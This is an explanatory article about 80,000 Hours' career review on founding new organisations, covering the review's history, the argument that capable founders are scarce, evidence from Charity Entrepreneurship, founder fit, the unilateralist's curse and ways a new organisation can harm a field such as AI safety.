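# 80,000 Hours' career review on founding new organisations

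## What the review is and how it has changed

80,000 Hours' *Founding new organisations* is an online career advice article about starting nonprofits and companies that tackle large social problems. It is one of a series of career reviews in which 80,000 Hours staff assess a career path and advise who should consider it. Its central claim is that there are many promising ideas for organisations to address pressing problems but comparatively few people able to carry them out, so those who can found one should seriously consider it. The claim is especially important for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. Funding for AI safety grew in 2025 and 2026, and people in the field disagree about whether a lack of founders is limiting its progress.

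### 80,000 Hours and its turn towards AI

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want to do good through their work. Its name is an estimate of the hours in a career, based on working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started it at Oxford in 2011, after a lecture they gave on career choice led several listeners to change their plans. 80,000 Hours reports that by early 2026 its advisers had spoken one to one with more than 7,500 people, and that over 3,000 had said the organisation led them to significantly change their career plans.

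80,000 Hours counts itself part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, a higher share than for any other factor, according to 80,000 Hours. Until April 2025 it was also legally a project of Effective Ventures, the charity group that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movement's influence sets the review apart from ordinary career advice. Todd and his colleagues judge a new charity against the best other use of the same money and people, and they take small chances of very large results seriously.

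In April 2025, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organisation would focus new effort on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Staff had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, so the main change was in what they would stop doing. They kept existing articles online but planned "little to no investigation" of careers unconnected with AI. They also invited others to fill the gap, for instance by starting an organisation to advise on careers in biosecurity or nuclear security, a small example of what the founding review recommends.

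### The verdict and the terms behind it

80,000 Hours marks founding as "Recommended" and says it may be the best way for someone well suited to the path to have a social impact. 80,000 Hours aims its list of high-impact careers at people who are "unusually ambitious and high-performing", so the recommendation does not support the idea that most people who care about a problem should start an organisation.

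80,000 Hours labels the review a "medium-depth investigation", as it does *Working at effective nonprofits*, but the page offers little evidence. The notes cite one empirical study, on the ages of successful American company founders. 80,000 Hours says "it seems like" few people can execute the available ideas, and that this is "probably" because founder skills are rare. It gives no count of ideas, founders or unspent dollars. Its judgement is best read as informed testimony, since the staff talk to many would-be founders and to the people who fund them.

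The review covers a wide range of problems. It opens with the example of Moderna, which scientists and investors founded in 2010 and which produced a COVID-19 vaccine ten years later. Its suggested projects range from lead poisoning and alternative proteins to biosecurity and AI governance, and the 80,000 Hours site menu lists it under "Other top paths", separately from AI-focused careers. The review therefore makes a general claim about pressing problems, and showing that the claim holds for AI safety in particular would require separate evidence.

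The argument relies heavily on four terms. One is *personal fit*, which means how well a person's abilities, motivation and circumstances suit a path, compared with that person's other options. Someone who would make a decent founder but an outstanding researcher therefore has poor personal fit with founding. An earlier 80,000 Hours profile, *Founding effective nonprofits (international development)*, listed grit, a taste for risk and deep knowledge of the area among the signs of good fit, and said that one reason to try the path was to find out whether one had them.

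*Career capital* means the skills, connections and reputation that help someone have more impact later. A founder whose charity closes after two years has still learned to raise money, set a strategy and manage people, and has met others in the field. 80,000 Hours therefore treats a failed venture as less of a loss than it looks, at least for the founder.

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours applies this idea to its own work. Its staff send hiring managers lists of promising candidates, and they carried out 491 such searches between 2023 and mid-2025. 80,000 Hours knew of about 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, and it did not take credit for people the employer would have found anyway. The same reasoning applies to a new charity. If a fundraising group brings in $100 and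 donors would have given $60 of it anyway, its counterfactual contribution is $40. That figure doesn't account for what its staff would otherwise have been doing.

A *funding bar* is the lowest expected cost-effectiveness at which a donor will support a project. A donor who wants to do the most good compares each proposal with other ways to use the money, now or in later years, and declines those that fall short. 80,000 Hours notes that different funders have different bars and often don't state them. A funder with a high bar can have a lot of unspent money and still reject most applicants.

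### From early blog posts to the 2026 title

80,000 Hours took an interest in founders almost from the start. Its archive of posts on entrepreneurship goes back to February 2012, and its site index lists a March 2013 post called *How to create the world's most effective charity*. *The entrepreneur*, published in 2014, made a fuller case using economics. It argued that too few people try new things because a founder bears the cost of the attempt, while much of the benefit goes to everyone who can copy it. It also said that the high chance of failure puts off people who want status. The 2014 advice already covered "innovative for-profits" as well as nonprofits, so the for-profit route added in the newest version of the review is a return to earlier advice.

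The profile on international development, which refers to 2017 as a future year, already made both points in the later argument about scarcity. Large foundations wanted to fund well-run aid programmes, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, said it had difficulty finding people able to run them. 80,000 Hours pointed to the Against Malaria Foundation, which had a staff of two and had gained over $10 million in donations by 2013 because of a GiveWell review four years earlier. The profile's rating was nonetheless a cautious "Sometimes recommended". The profile was exploratory, and the staff said they were very uncertain how easily anyone could find such an opening before governments or other nonprofits did.

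80,000 Hours' *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (2020) was more cautious still. Arden Koehler published this list of fourteen options in August after asking six advisers which paths people undervalued. She gave "Nonprofit entrepreneurship" a short entry and explained that it was too risky to count as a priority path. She wrote that most new organisations struggle, and that a new one can set an area back because it draws money and people away from others. She advised against setting out to become a founder. She thought people should work on a problem first, and start something only if they came across a gap that no existing organisation could fill.

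Fifteen months later, on 10 November 2021, 80,000 Hours published the full review. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists it as Benjamin Todd's *Founder of new projects tackling top problems* and dates it 20 September 2023. Todd's authorship fits the text, in which the writer recalls starting 80,000 Hours out of frustration with existing career advice. By October 2025, 80,000 Hours listed "Founder of new projects" among its top-recommended careers. For a time, the site menu used the shorter label "Be a founder". By mid-2026 the present title had replaced both, and the index dates the latest change to the review to 10 June 2026.

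80,000 Hours once considered founding an organisation too risky for its priority list and now ranks it among its top recommendations. Neither version of the review explains the change. The practical advice has changed less. The current version still tells people without an idea to take a job in the problem area first, much as Koehler did in 2020.

### What the newer version adds

The current version of 80,000 Hours' *Founder of new projects tackling top problems* makes few changes to the older version's argument but many to its practical advice. The verdict, depth label and summary are the same, as are the sentences on the scarcity of people able to execute ideas and on donors who would give more if more projects met their bar. Neither sentence includes a figure or date in either version, so readers cannot tell which year's funding conditions they describe.

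The newer version's largest addition to the reasoning is a case for starting a for-profit company. Both versions open with Moderna and mention investors in passing, but the older one does not make this case. If customers will pay to have the problem addressed, a company can raise money from private investors, who have far more of it than philanthropists, and can often grow much larger than a typical nonprofit. It also leaves donations free for work that no customer would buy. 80,000 Hours warns that investors who do not care about impact may never ask whether the company is helping, so the founders must ask this themselves.

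A second addition covers the use of AI models as staff. 80,000 Hours suggests that founders use them as tutors and expert consultants, and expects that running an organisation may come to resemble managing a large team of AI workers. This could weaken or strengthen the review's central claim about the scarcity of founders. Founders might become less scarce if AI supplies more of the general skills they need. But if judgement and leadership remain the hard part, each capable founder can do more than before, so a shortage of founders does more harm. The newer text keeps the scarcity claim unchanged and does not discuss these possibilities.

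The revision also adds a passage on building AI applications. 80,000 Hours argues that markets will pay for most useful applications but do badly where the benefits are spread thinly across many people, arrive late or are hard to measure. One example is a tool that helps a society make better decisions about AI. Such a tool is more attractive if it improves as the underlying models improve, because it then works best when AI is advancing fastest and the dangers are greatest. This advice is in some tension with the for-profit route, because a company needs paying customers and the applications that markets neglect have few of them. Some founders may solve this by selling to governments, for instance, but many such projects would presumably still depend on donors.

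The other changes expand the review's directory of resources. For people who want to build tools that reduce AI risks, it now lists the Safe AI Fund, Catalyze Impact and the UK government's AI Security Institute as possible sources of money or support. It also names Founding to Give, a programme for people who intend to start companies and donate the proceeds. The number of idea lists grew from six to eleven, and three of the five new lists concern AI. This emphasis on AI fits the organisation's 2025 shift, although the review has kept its material on global health and animal welfare.

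Despite that shift, 80,000 Hours still tells founders to expect to need 5–10 years to get something off the ground. It also considers it plausible that AI companies will develop AGI within the next decade. It thinks this is more likely to happen from 2030 to 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period a probability above 50%. If AGI arrives in either period, an organisation started in 2026 to prepare for it might mature only afterwards. The review contains no separate advice for founders who expect AGI that soon.

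### Who funds the advice

A note in the older version discloses that Open Philanthropy is 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The current version has the same note but uses the name Coefficient Giving, which the foundation adopted in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The foundation's main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

80,000 Hours depends heavily on one foundation, Coefficient Giving. The organisation's *Our donors* puts total donations received by January 2026 at about £45 million and lists Coefficient Giving as the only donor to have given over £20 million. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, gave between £1 million and £2 million. On these figures, Coefficient Giving has supplied at least two-fifths of all donations.

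80,000 Hours relies on Coefficient Giving for much of its income, which bears directly on the claim that donors would give more if they had more good projects to fund. Coefficient Giving is a large funder of AI safety, and the review directs founders with bigger projects to its staff and recommends one of its calls for proposals as a source of ideas. A funder gains from a larger and stronger pool of applicants whether or not most of them succeed, while the applicants bear much of the loss if they fail. A shortage of fundable projects also always depends on the standard the donor sets. If Coefficient Giving lowered its standard or assessed proposals faster, more projects would get money without any new founders. Because 80,000 Hours depends on the foundation's money, it is not well placed to make that argument in public.

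The relationship also means that people at 80,000 Hours are likely to know better than most outsiders what the foundation wants and cannot find. They disclose the funding, and nothing suggests that the foundation shaped the text. GiveWell had met the same problem years earlier in a different field, when it had difficulty finding people to run aid programmes. Still, for AI safety the claim needs support from outside this relationship, such as figures on how many proposals funders receive, how many they reject and why.

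## The argument that founders are scarce and valuable

80,000 Hours makes its case for founding in a few short paragraphs, which amount to six premises:

1. There are many promising ideas for organisations to tackle pressing problems, and few people able to carry them out.
2. Founder skills are probably rare, so people who have them do a lot of good by using them.
3. Donors would give more each year if more projects met their funding bar.
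4. An organisation multiplies its founder's work and can continue without the founder.
5. A small chance of a very large success can be worth taking.
6. Founding builds career capital even when the organisation fails.

The argument depends mostly on the claims about scarcity. If capable founders were plentiful, someone else would start the organisation, and the world would get its benefits anyway.

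### The Moderna example

In 80,000 Hours' account of Moderna, the founders saw that new research on RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, could lead to vaccines for many diseases. Few companies were working on this, so the founders started one. When COVID-19 arrived, Moderna developed a vaccine within weeks, and 80,000 Hours thinks the vaccine has probably saved millions of lives.

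Derrick Rossi, one of Moderna's founders, pitched the idea to the scientist and investor Timothy Springer by talking about stem cells and about turning the body's cells into drug factories, according to Literary Hub's *On the Intellectual Property Battle Behind the COVID-19 Vaccine*. His example was a rare genetic disease. Moderna developed its first RNA vaccine, against influenza, only in 2015. Its COVID-19 vaccine was partly luck, but it also counts in favour of founding, because a capable organisation can turn to problems that nobody had in mind at the start. Rossi also had help that few readers of a career guide will start with. Springer told him not to do it alone and suggested Robert Langer, an MIT professor who had been involved in dozens of companies, and by 2017 Moderna had raised about $2 billion from investors.

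Moderna's counterfactual impact is also smaller than the number of lives its vaccine saved. BioNTech, a German company founded in 2008, was working on the same technology, and Time magazine reported that its vaccine with Pfizer was the first of this type to reach widespread use. So there would still have been an RNA vaccine against COVID-19 without Moderna. But Moderna provided a second supply while doses were short, which may well have saved a great many lives.

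80,000 Hours chose Moderna as an example because it succeeded. The example shows that founders can sometimes do an enormous amount of good, but not how often they do. To judge that, a reader would need to know what happened to the other biotechnology companies that started around 2010 with able founders and a plausible gap to fill.

### Are ideas, founders or money in short supply?

80,000 Hours doesn't measure how scarce founders are, and it qualifies the claim by saying that the most obvious ideas are often taken. A founder therefore usually needs some edge over other people who want to do good, such as a discovery, expertise or unusual motivation. This makes a long public list of ideas weak evidence that there are many good openings.

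Some of the best figures come from Charity Entrepreneurship, a British incubator also called Ambitious Impact (AIM) since 2024. It researches ideas for charities, recruits people to carry them out, helps them find co-founders and gives them a two-month course. In its annual report, Charity Entrepreneurship (2025) described three rounds of research that started with around 130, 240 and 240 ideas and ended with three, four and four recommendations, or fewer than one idea in fifty. Its main programme launched nine charities that year, not all of them from those lists. Ideas that meet the incubator's standard look nearly as scarce as founders.

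Ideas for new charities may not run out, though. In Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), AIM's chief executive, Samantha Kagel, said that new charities often lead to ideas for others. After an AIM charity succeeded in India with "kangaroo care" (holding premature babies skin to skin), AIM launched another to do the same in Nigeria.

The evidence that good founders are rare is somewhat stronger, although it comes from the same incubator. Charity Entrepreneurship guesses that fewer than 5% of people are suited to founding a nonprofit. It finds that the top fifth of its founders typically produce most of the impact, and that its selection scores correlate at about 0.7 with how the charities are doing two years later. It therefore thinks that training 50 founders instead of 30 might increase total impact by only a fifth.

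A correlation of 0.7 would be remarkably high for predicting how people will perform, and the incubator doesn't explain how it measured the outcomes. It also can't observe how most of the applicants it rejected would have done as founders. AIM received over 3,000 applications for two rounds of Founding to Give, its programme for company founders, and selected 38 people. That ratio depends on the number of places as well as the supply of talent.

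Even a rare skill is valuable only if no one else would have filled the same gap. If two able people are about to start the same charity, the one who goes first mostly just makes it start sooner. A founder's particular advantage therefore matters a lot, because someone who sees an opening through years of specialist work is less likely to have someone else about to start the same thing than someone who took the idea from a popular list.

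Existing organisations can fill gaps too. Founders Pledge's *Want to start a nonprofit?* warns that a new malaria charity could take donations from the Against Malaria Foundation, which it considers one of the best charities. It suggests that people with a new idea offer it to an established organisation first. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Why founding charities is one of the highest impact things one can* argues instead that large institutions are very hard to change from inside. It says GiveWell's founders would have achieved much less if they had joined Charity Navigator, an older charity-rating organisation. A founder probably adds little if an established organisation wants the project and would run it well, but much more if that organisation has different aims.

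Charity Entrepreneurship finds that donors readily supply a new charity's first $150,000 or so. Money is harder to raise in years two to five, when an average charity might need about $2 million in total. More founders would compete for the same limited funds at that stage. In March 2025 the incubator secured $500,000 a year for three years to help fill this gap, which would cover roughly one average charity. So donors may want more new projects but still leave good ones short of money later. AI safety has different donors, and the balance there may not be the same.

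### Leverage, long odds and career capital

Charity Entrepreneurship argues that founding a charity gives people unusual leverage, because an individual can work perhaps 40 to 60 hours a week, while even a small charity with five staff and a budget of $1 million can do far more. Joey Savoie (2018), who co-founded the incubator, adds that a charity can have "passive impact", meaning that it can keep doing good after the founder has left.

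Both benefits are smaller than they first appear, because the staff and donors would otherwise have done something else. Charity Entrepreneurship accepts this and notes that the reduction can be large for a founder who hires and raises money only within effective altruism. A charity's ability to outlast its founder isn't always good, since a mediocre charity can also keep using people and money for years. Kagel told Coefficient Giving that "the real failures are when orgs have middling impact for too long".

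The argument for accepting long odds relies on expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* compares a 10% chance of saving 200 lives with a 90% chance of saving 10. The long shot saves 20 lives on average and the safer option saves 9. Saving one life doesn't make it less valuable to save another, whereas a second $10 million improves a person's life much less than the first, which is why most people sensibly avoid such gambles in private life. 80,000 Hours also thinks that long shots attract less competition, because officials and nonprofit managers lose more from a visible failure than they gain from a success.

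This reasoning is sound if the probabilities are roughly right. If the real chance of saving the 200 lives is 4%, the long shot saves only 8 on average and the safer option is better. People can misjudge their chances by much more than that. The same article reports that over 75% of players in the top division of American college basketball expected to turn professional, but only 2% did. 80,000 Hours concedes that nobody knows such probabilities with much confidence, but its impression is that people trying to do good are more often too timid than too bold.

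Founders learn from a charity that fails, but they would also have learned something in another job. 80,000 Hours says that many people learn more in a structured job with close mentoring, and that someone whose project fails will probably have "at least similarly good career capital" to what they would have had otherwise. If so, career capital makes failure less damaging to a founder's career but gives most people little extra reason to found an organisation.

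### Why projects miss the funding bar

80,000 Hours gives five reasons why a new project may be less cost-effective than its founders expect:

- **Overoptimism:** Estimates usually fall when someone does them more carefully, and pilots tend to do better than full-scale programmes.
- **Counterfactuals:** Some of the benefit would have happened anyway.
- **The staff's other options:** People who could have done good elsewhere cost more than their salaries.
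- **Indirect harm:** The project might damage the work of others, for instance through bad publicity.
- **Delay:** Benefits that take a long time to arrive count for less.

An invented example shows how these reasons combine. One unit is the good that a capable employee does in a year at an existing organisation. A new project has a 10% chance of producing 100 units and otherwise produces nothing. Of those 100 units, 30% would have happened anyway. The project's two founders give up 5 units of other work over two and a half years. There is also a 2% chance that the project does 50 units of harm. The table compares this project with one that has a 5% chance of success.

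| | 10% chance of success | 5% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Expected good | 10 | 5 |
| Would have happened anyway | −3 | −1.5 |
| Team's other options | −5 | −5 |
| Expected harm | −1 | −1 |
| **Net result** | **+1** | **−2.5** |

The project breaks even at a success rate of about 8.6%, so it is worthwhile at 10% but not at 5%. Few founders could tell which of those was closer to their own chance. Even at 10%, the gain disappears if 40% of the benefit would have happened anyway, or if delay reduces the value of the benefit by a seventh.

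Founders can improve these odds by first testing a very small version of the idea, as 80,000 Hours advises. Suppose the team spends 1 of its 5 units on a test that lets it abandon half of all such projects, and the test never rejects one that would have succeeded. The team then spends an average of 3 units of its time instead of 5. The net result rises to +3 at a 10% chance of success and to −0.5 at 5%. Real tests will sometimes be wrong, but a founder willing to stop early can start with less certainty.

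Savoie's 2018 talk included a real calculation of this kind by Peter Hurford, who assumed an 85% chance that a charity would achieve nothing and a 15% chance that GiveWell would recommend it. He concluded that an average staff member would do as much good as someone donating $400,000 to highly effective charities. Savoie's team made a more pessimistic version and got $200,000. Hurford took his numbers from the experience of Charity Science Health, which Savoie's team had founded and which had already won GiveWell's support. One promising charity is a poor basis for estimating how often others will succeed.

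### Charity Entrepreneurship's track record

The best evidence on outcomes comes from the charities that Charity Entrepreneurship has launched. Its *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023) covered 23 charities from four years. The incubator estimated that 40% matched or exceeded the cost-effectiveness of the strongest charities in their fields. Another 40% were in a "steady state", with some impact but lower or less clear cost-effectiveness. The remaining 20% had closed or might close. The incubator placed new charities in the steady-state group for their first year.

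The incubator made these estimates itself, in a post that also invited applications to its programme. One reader called the success rates implausibly good for such young and small charities. Another asked whether the method was circular, since the incubator picks ideas that its own research rates highly and might then rely on the same research to judge the results. Savoie agreed that this was a concern and said that outside evaluation was the better solution. He defended the 40% by arguing that few charities compete on cost-effectiveness and that a charity can succeed while staying small. He thought perhaps one in 25 had a significant chance of becoming very large. 80,000 Hours' argument for long odds is about these very large successes, which are much rarer than 40%.

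Outside evidence is more limited. AIM reported in 2024 that it had launched more than 40 charities, over half of them in the previous two years, and that the vast majority had been assessed only internally. It listed six better-established charities that had outside reviews or major grants. GiveWell, for example, recommended $3.3 million for Suvita, which sends vaccination reminders to parents in India, and estimated that its programmes were 23 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. But a grant can also mean that a funder wants to find out whether a programme works. GiveWell recommended $500,000 for a trial of Family Empowerment Media's radio campaigns in Nigeria, though it had not evaluated that charity in depth.

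By March 2025, nine of the charities, or almost 20% of those launched, had received GiveWell funding. This probably understates the share that outsiders rate highly, because many of the charities were new and some work on animal welfare, which GiveWell doesn't fund. In *AIM*, Giving What We Can says it knows of no impact-focused evaluator that has directly assessed the incubation programme as a whole. An evaluator would need to consider what the founders, staff and donors would have done without the programme. Kagel says AIM counts staff time as a cost when it estimates impact, but Charity Entrepreneurship has described its own impact estimates as "very rough best guesses".

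Kagel said in a 2026 interview that about 25% of AIM's organisations shut down within two years, and that the figure could be higher. She distinguishes between ideas that don't work and good ideas that teams carry out badly, often because the co-founders fall out. The Maternal Health Initiative closed after collecting its own data and finding that the research behind its programme was shaky. Kagel considers this a useful failure because AIM learned from it. Coefficient Giving, which published the interview, is connected to AIM through its main funders, whose foundation, Good Ventures, supplied about £1.95 million of AIM's £4.3 million income in the year to March 2025.

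These results come from a highly selected group. AIM says it selects 10 to 20 participants for each programme from thousands of applications. They receive a researched idea, training and help finding a co-founder, and roughly 85% get funding for their first year. Someone who starts a charity alone should expect worse odds. AIM's charities also mostly work on health, poverty and animal welfare, where staff can often count the people or animals they help and compare the results with the cost. An AI safety organisation that trains researchers or advises governments has much less to count, so its founders could work for years without learning whether they had succeeded.

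## Who should found an organisation, and how a new one can do harm

Because feedback can be slow, people need ways to judge whether they suit the work before they found an organisation. 80,000 Hours lists eight things a founder needs. It gives an early sign for some, and its wider advice suggests signs for the rest.

| What a founder needs | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| A good enough idea | A discovery, expertise or motivation that others in the field lack |
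| The ability to convince funders | A funder agrees that the project has a reasonable chance of beating its bar |
| Strong motivation | The founder can hardly imagine working on anything else for the next 5–10 years |
| Leadership potential | One or two people agree to support the idea |
| Generalist skills | The founder handles many unfamiliar tasks "just well enough", with little training |
| Knowledge of the area | The founder has spent about a year or more meeting people in the field |
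| Good judgement | The founder's past decisions of a similar kind turned out well |
| Room to fail | The founder has savings, a backup plan or a job to return to |

The leadership test is easy to pass because many founders who now seem formidable did not seem so when they started. Friends may agree to help out of kindness, so agreement is stronger evidence when someone gives up a job or a weekend to do it.

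Motivation matters because most start-ups lose key people or see major projects fail at some point. Successful founders are typically obsessed with their idea, according to 80,000 Hours, but obsession can impair judgement. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, first written by Wiblin and Lempel (2018), warns that entrepreneurs can become so convinced of their mission that they cut legal and ethical corners. An obsessed founder may also be slow to accept that the idea is poor. It may be safer to care more about the problem than about one solution, and 80,000 Hours has seen people found organisations because they cared about a problem, such as factory farming.

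Judgement is harder to check than the other requirements. Unlike a company, which loses its customers if its product is useless, a charity can keep its donors while running a useless programme, so its leader has to notice the mistake. The review contains no test of judgement, but the article on accidental harm recommends trusting people according to their record on similar decisions. Would-be founders could apply that standard to themselves by writing down predictions about their field and checking them later.

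80,000 Hours' review says people can often gain the knowledge and connections they need for AI safety or biosecurity in about a year if they make meeting people their top priority, but its article on harm recommends at least one to three years before leading an independent or high-stakes project, and longer in very technical areas. The longer period seems better for someone who wants to influence AI policy, though a year may be plenty for someone building a small research tool that nobody has to use.

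### Testing an idea, or finding one

Someone who already has an idea can check several of these requirements at once by trying it out. 80,000 Hours recommends testing a very small version of the idea to settle one major uncertainty. Founders should work out the least evidence that would justify the next level of funding, get it, then repeat the process on a larger scale. They can do this alongside a job or full-time for a few months. For example, someone who wants to start a body to investigate AI accidents could try investigating one to see whether the company involved will share its records, since hiring ten investigators wouldn't help if no company would.

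People without an idea should usually work in the problem area first. 80,000 Hours often meets people who decide to become entrepreneurs before they have an idea, and finds they tend to settle on one that sounds reasonable but isn't especially good. It thinks the ideal job is a generalist role in a small, fast-growing organisation, where the employee can practise hiring, management and finance. Research or policy work can also reveal gaps that outsiders would miss. Those who can afford it might take 3–12 months off to explore ideas.

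Business founders often doubt that anyone can succeed with someone else's idea. 80,000 Hours thinks this is less true of nonprofits, and Charity Entrepreneurship's whole programme depends on founders being able to succeed with ideas they didn't come up with. 80,000 Hours doesn't generally recommend starting an ordinary company as practice for founding a charity later, because the founder may be unable to leave the company for 5–10 years.

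### Age and experience

The only statistical evidence in the review concerns companies. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) studied 2.7 million people who started American companies between 2007 and 2014 and went on to hire at least one employee. Their average age at founding was 41.9, compared with 45.0 for founders of the fastest-growing 1 in 1,000 companies. A 50-year-old founder was 1.8 times as likely as a 30-year-old to reach the top tier of growth, and founders in their early twenties had the lowest chance. Experience in the same industry also predicted much higher rates of success.

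These results are good evidence against the idea that founders need to be young, but weaker evidence that a particular 30-year-old should wait. The 50-year-olds in the data chose to start a company at that age, and they may have had better ideas or more savings than others their age. The chances being compared are also very small. If a 30-year-old had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the top tier, a 50-year-old would have a 1.8 in 1,000 chance.

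80,000 Hours expects age and industry experience to help in projects that aim to do good, but it cites no data on nonprofits. The finding about experience seems more likely to apply to charities than the finding about age, since a charity's founder also needs to know whom to hire and which approaches have already failed. Growth is a poorer measure of success for a charity than for a company, because a charity can grow by pleasing donors without helping people more. Few people have spent twenty years in AI safety, so an older founder's experience will usually come from a related field such as computer security or auditing.

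### Whom Coefficient Giving wants to fund

Experience of that kind counts for a lot in Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for people to start AI safety organisations. In Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for applicants, staff say they want founders who are ambitious, move quickly, put impact first and can build excellent teams. They are particularly interested in people with any one of several strengths, including:

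- strong technical ability or deep research expertise in machine learning
- experience of building complex or security-critical systems
- experience of auditing AI systems or attacking them to find their weaknesses
- a record of founding or expanding organisations
- exceptional communication skills or a talent for spotting able people

An experienced company founder who is new to AI safety could therefore be a strong candidate for Coefficient Giving, whereas 80,000 Hours would want that person to learn the field first. The difference is partly reduced because Coefficient Giving strongly recommends that applicants talk to people already working on the problem before they launch anything. It is also willing to pay competitive salaries, which makes founding more realistic for people without savings.

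Coefficient Giving gives two reasons not to found an organisation. It suggests that people who can't commit considerable time over several years consider joining an important team instead. It also says some projects belong inside an existing organisation that already has the expertise, relationships or reputation they need. Applicants with such a project can ask for funding to start a new team there. Neither reason concerns the harm a new organisation might do.

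### How a new organisation can set back its field

The review discusses harm only briefly. It counts harm among a project's costs and advises founders to limit the downsides and build connections that help them avoid setting back the field. A separate article on accidental harm explains why this matters more in some fields. 80,000 Hours considers global health relatively safe because it is large and well established, and people can often measure success. Young fields are more fragile if their reputation is unsettled, experts disagree and nobody can easily tell what is working. 80,000 Hours thinks AI policy and strategy may be the riskiest area it recommends. Charity Entrepreneurship's record is therefore a poor guide to how often AI safety organisations do harm.

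Some harm comes from inexperience. A newcomer who learns that a technology could serve as a weapon might publicise the danger to get politicians to act, and so alert people who would use it. Founders can also harm other people in their field. If a founder pitches a half-finished idea to every wealthy donor in the field and seems naive, those donors may refuse to meet the next person with a similar idea. On a far larger scale, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX damaged the reputation of effective altruism, because FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he was earning money to give it away.

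80,000 Hours also gives examples from its own history. In its early days it promoted "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate more) because the idea brought easy publicity. Many people still think this is its main recommendation, despite several corrections. 80,000 Hours also believes that announcing its research on careers led others in effective altruism to delay starting something similar. A founder who announces a project and then neglects it causes the same delay without providing any benefit.

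An early organisation can also shape a field for the better. In a talk on avoiding accidental harm, Dalton and Vollmer pointed out that the reputation of the first person to talk about safe AI may become linked to the idea. Whether that is good or bad depends on who would otherwise have gone first.

A project can also do harm by attracting people and money that would have done more good elsewhere. The harm is greater when the founder is an unusually good salesperson and donors can't tell which projects are best. Every founder needs to be able to convince funders, but this skill makes a bad project more harmful.

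80,000 Hours recommends ruling out options with a large possible downside when there are alternatives. It also advises founders to ask whether anyone else has similar plans, seek more scrutiny as the stakes rise, and avoid steps that are hard to reverse. Growing too fast is one such step, because shrinking again means firing people. Coefficient Giving wants founders whose ideas are going well after three months to apply for money to expand. Three months may be enough to show that a research tool works, but it is a very short time to learn how a new advocacy group affects other people's relations with a government.

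### The unilateralist's curse

Some mistakes become more likely as more people can make them. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group whose members all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. They showed that if each member acts only on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group. They called this the unilateralist's curse. It arises because members' estimates of the step's value differ, and a single overoptimistic member can take it.

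Suppose a project would do one unit of harm. Each person's estimate of its value is correct on average, with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each person then has a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking the project is good. If *n* people judge it independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake and goes ahead is 1 − 0.841ⁿ, or 58% for five people and 82% for ten.

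Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone. As a practical version of this, 80,000 Hours advises founders to discuss the project with informed people and drop it if a significant minority expect it to do significant harm. Founders can worry much less about people who merely think the project won't achieve anything.

A veto also blocks some good projects. In the same example, if the project would do one unit of good and any three of ten people could stop it by judging it harmful, they would stop it about 20% of the time. Requiring a majority in favour would stop it only about 1% of the time and would still block nearly every project that does one unit of harm. A minority veto therefore makes most sense when the possible harm is much larger than the possible good. 80,000 Hours' rule is milder than the veto in this example because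 it counts only people who expect significant harm. Any voting rule works less well in practice than in the example, because people in a small field influence one another and can all make the same mistake.

History gives some reason to doubt that the curse does much damage overall. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, quotes its concession that adopting the principle throughout history might not have had a net benefit. Much progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and people already face strong pressure to conform. One of the reply's examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who showed in 1847 that handwashing saved patients' lives. 80,000 Hours uses him as a warning, because his conflicts with colleagues led them to dismiss him as a crank and abandon handwashing, and thousands of patients died. The two readings are compatible,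 since he was right to act on his own evidence but might have saved many more lives if he had worked better with his colleagues.

The unilateralist's curse applies less directly to founding an organisation than to publishing a dangerous discovery, which one person can do alone. A founder usually needs money and staff, so a few other people have to agree. But the curse still applies if nine funders reject a project as too dangerous and a tenth funds it, because the project then goes ahead on the judgement of the most optimistic funder.

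### Should AI safety founders avoid risk?

In 2025 Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the AI safety training programme MATS, argued that the field should attract more people with a founder's tolerance for risk. A critic answered that AI safety founders should be risk-averse. Investors like bold founders because an investor can lose only the money invested, while the possible gain has no limit. An investor who puts $1 million into each of ten companies still doubles the money if nine fail and one returns $20 million. A donor to AI safety can do worse than waste the money, because a charity can cause harm that outweighs the good the other grants do. If one of ten charities does 20 units of good, another does 30 units of harm and the other eight have no effect, the donor has made things worse. A start-up that speeds up the development of more capable AI could do this kind of harm.

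Kidd replied that most AI safety start-ups would find it fairly hard to do serious harm, especially harm that outweighed their expected benefits, because so much of the economy is already working to make AI more capable. He made exceptions for a new frontier AI company, perhaps the size of the French developer Mistral, and for a "toxic advocacy org". He wondered whether to add Mechanize, a start-up that former staff of the research group Epoch AI founded to automate work.

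Kidd's argument is persuasive about AI capabilities, since a small start-up adds little to what a huge industry would do anyway. It is less persuasive about other harms, because AI safety is a far smaller field than AI development, and one organisation can do much more damage to the field's reputation or its relations with governments. His exception for toxic advocacy groups suggests that he accepts part of this.

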